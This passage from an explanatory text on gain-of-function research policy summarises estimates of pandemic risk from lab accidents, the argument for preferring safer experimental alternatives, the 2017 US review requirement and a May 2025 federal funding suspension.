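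Gryphon estimated that the chance of an accident in American research causing a pandemic is between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover other countries, which gives a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or about 0.8% to 33% over 50 years. A careful assessment narrowed the disagreement from a factor of millions to a factor of 50, but the low and high estimates could still justify opposite policies.

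*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* argues for comparing each experiment with safer ways of learning similar things. When the United States lifted its pause in 2017, it adopted part of this idea by requiring reviewers to ask whether a less dangerous method could answer the same question equally well. Reviewers could reject an experiment that had a safer substitute without knowing the exact chance of an accident.

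The argument continued despite the policy. In May 2025, more than ten years after the first pause, President Donald Trump ordered officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a new policy.
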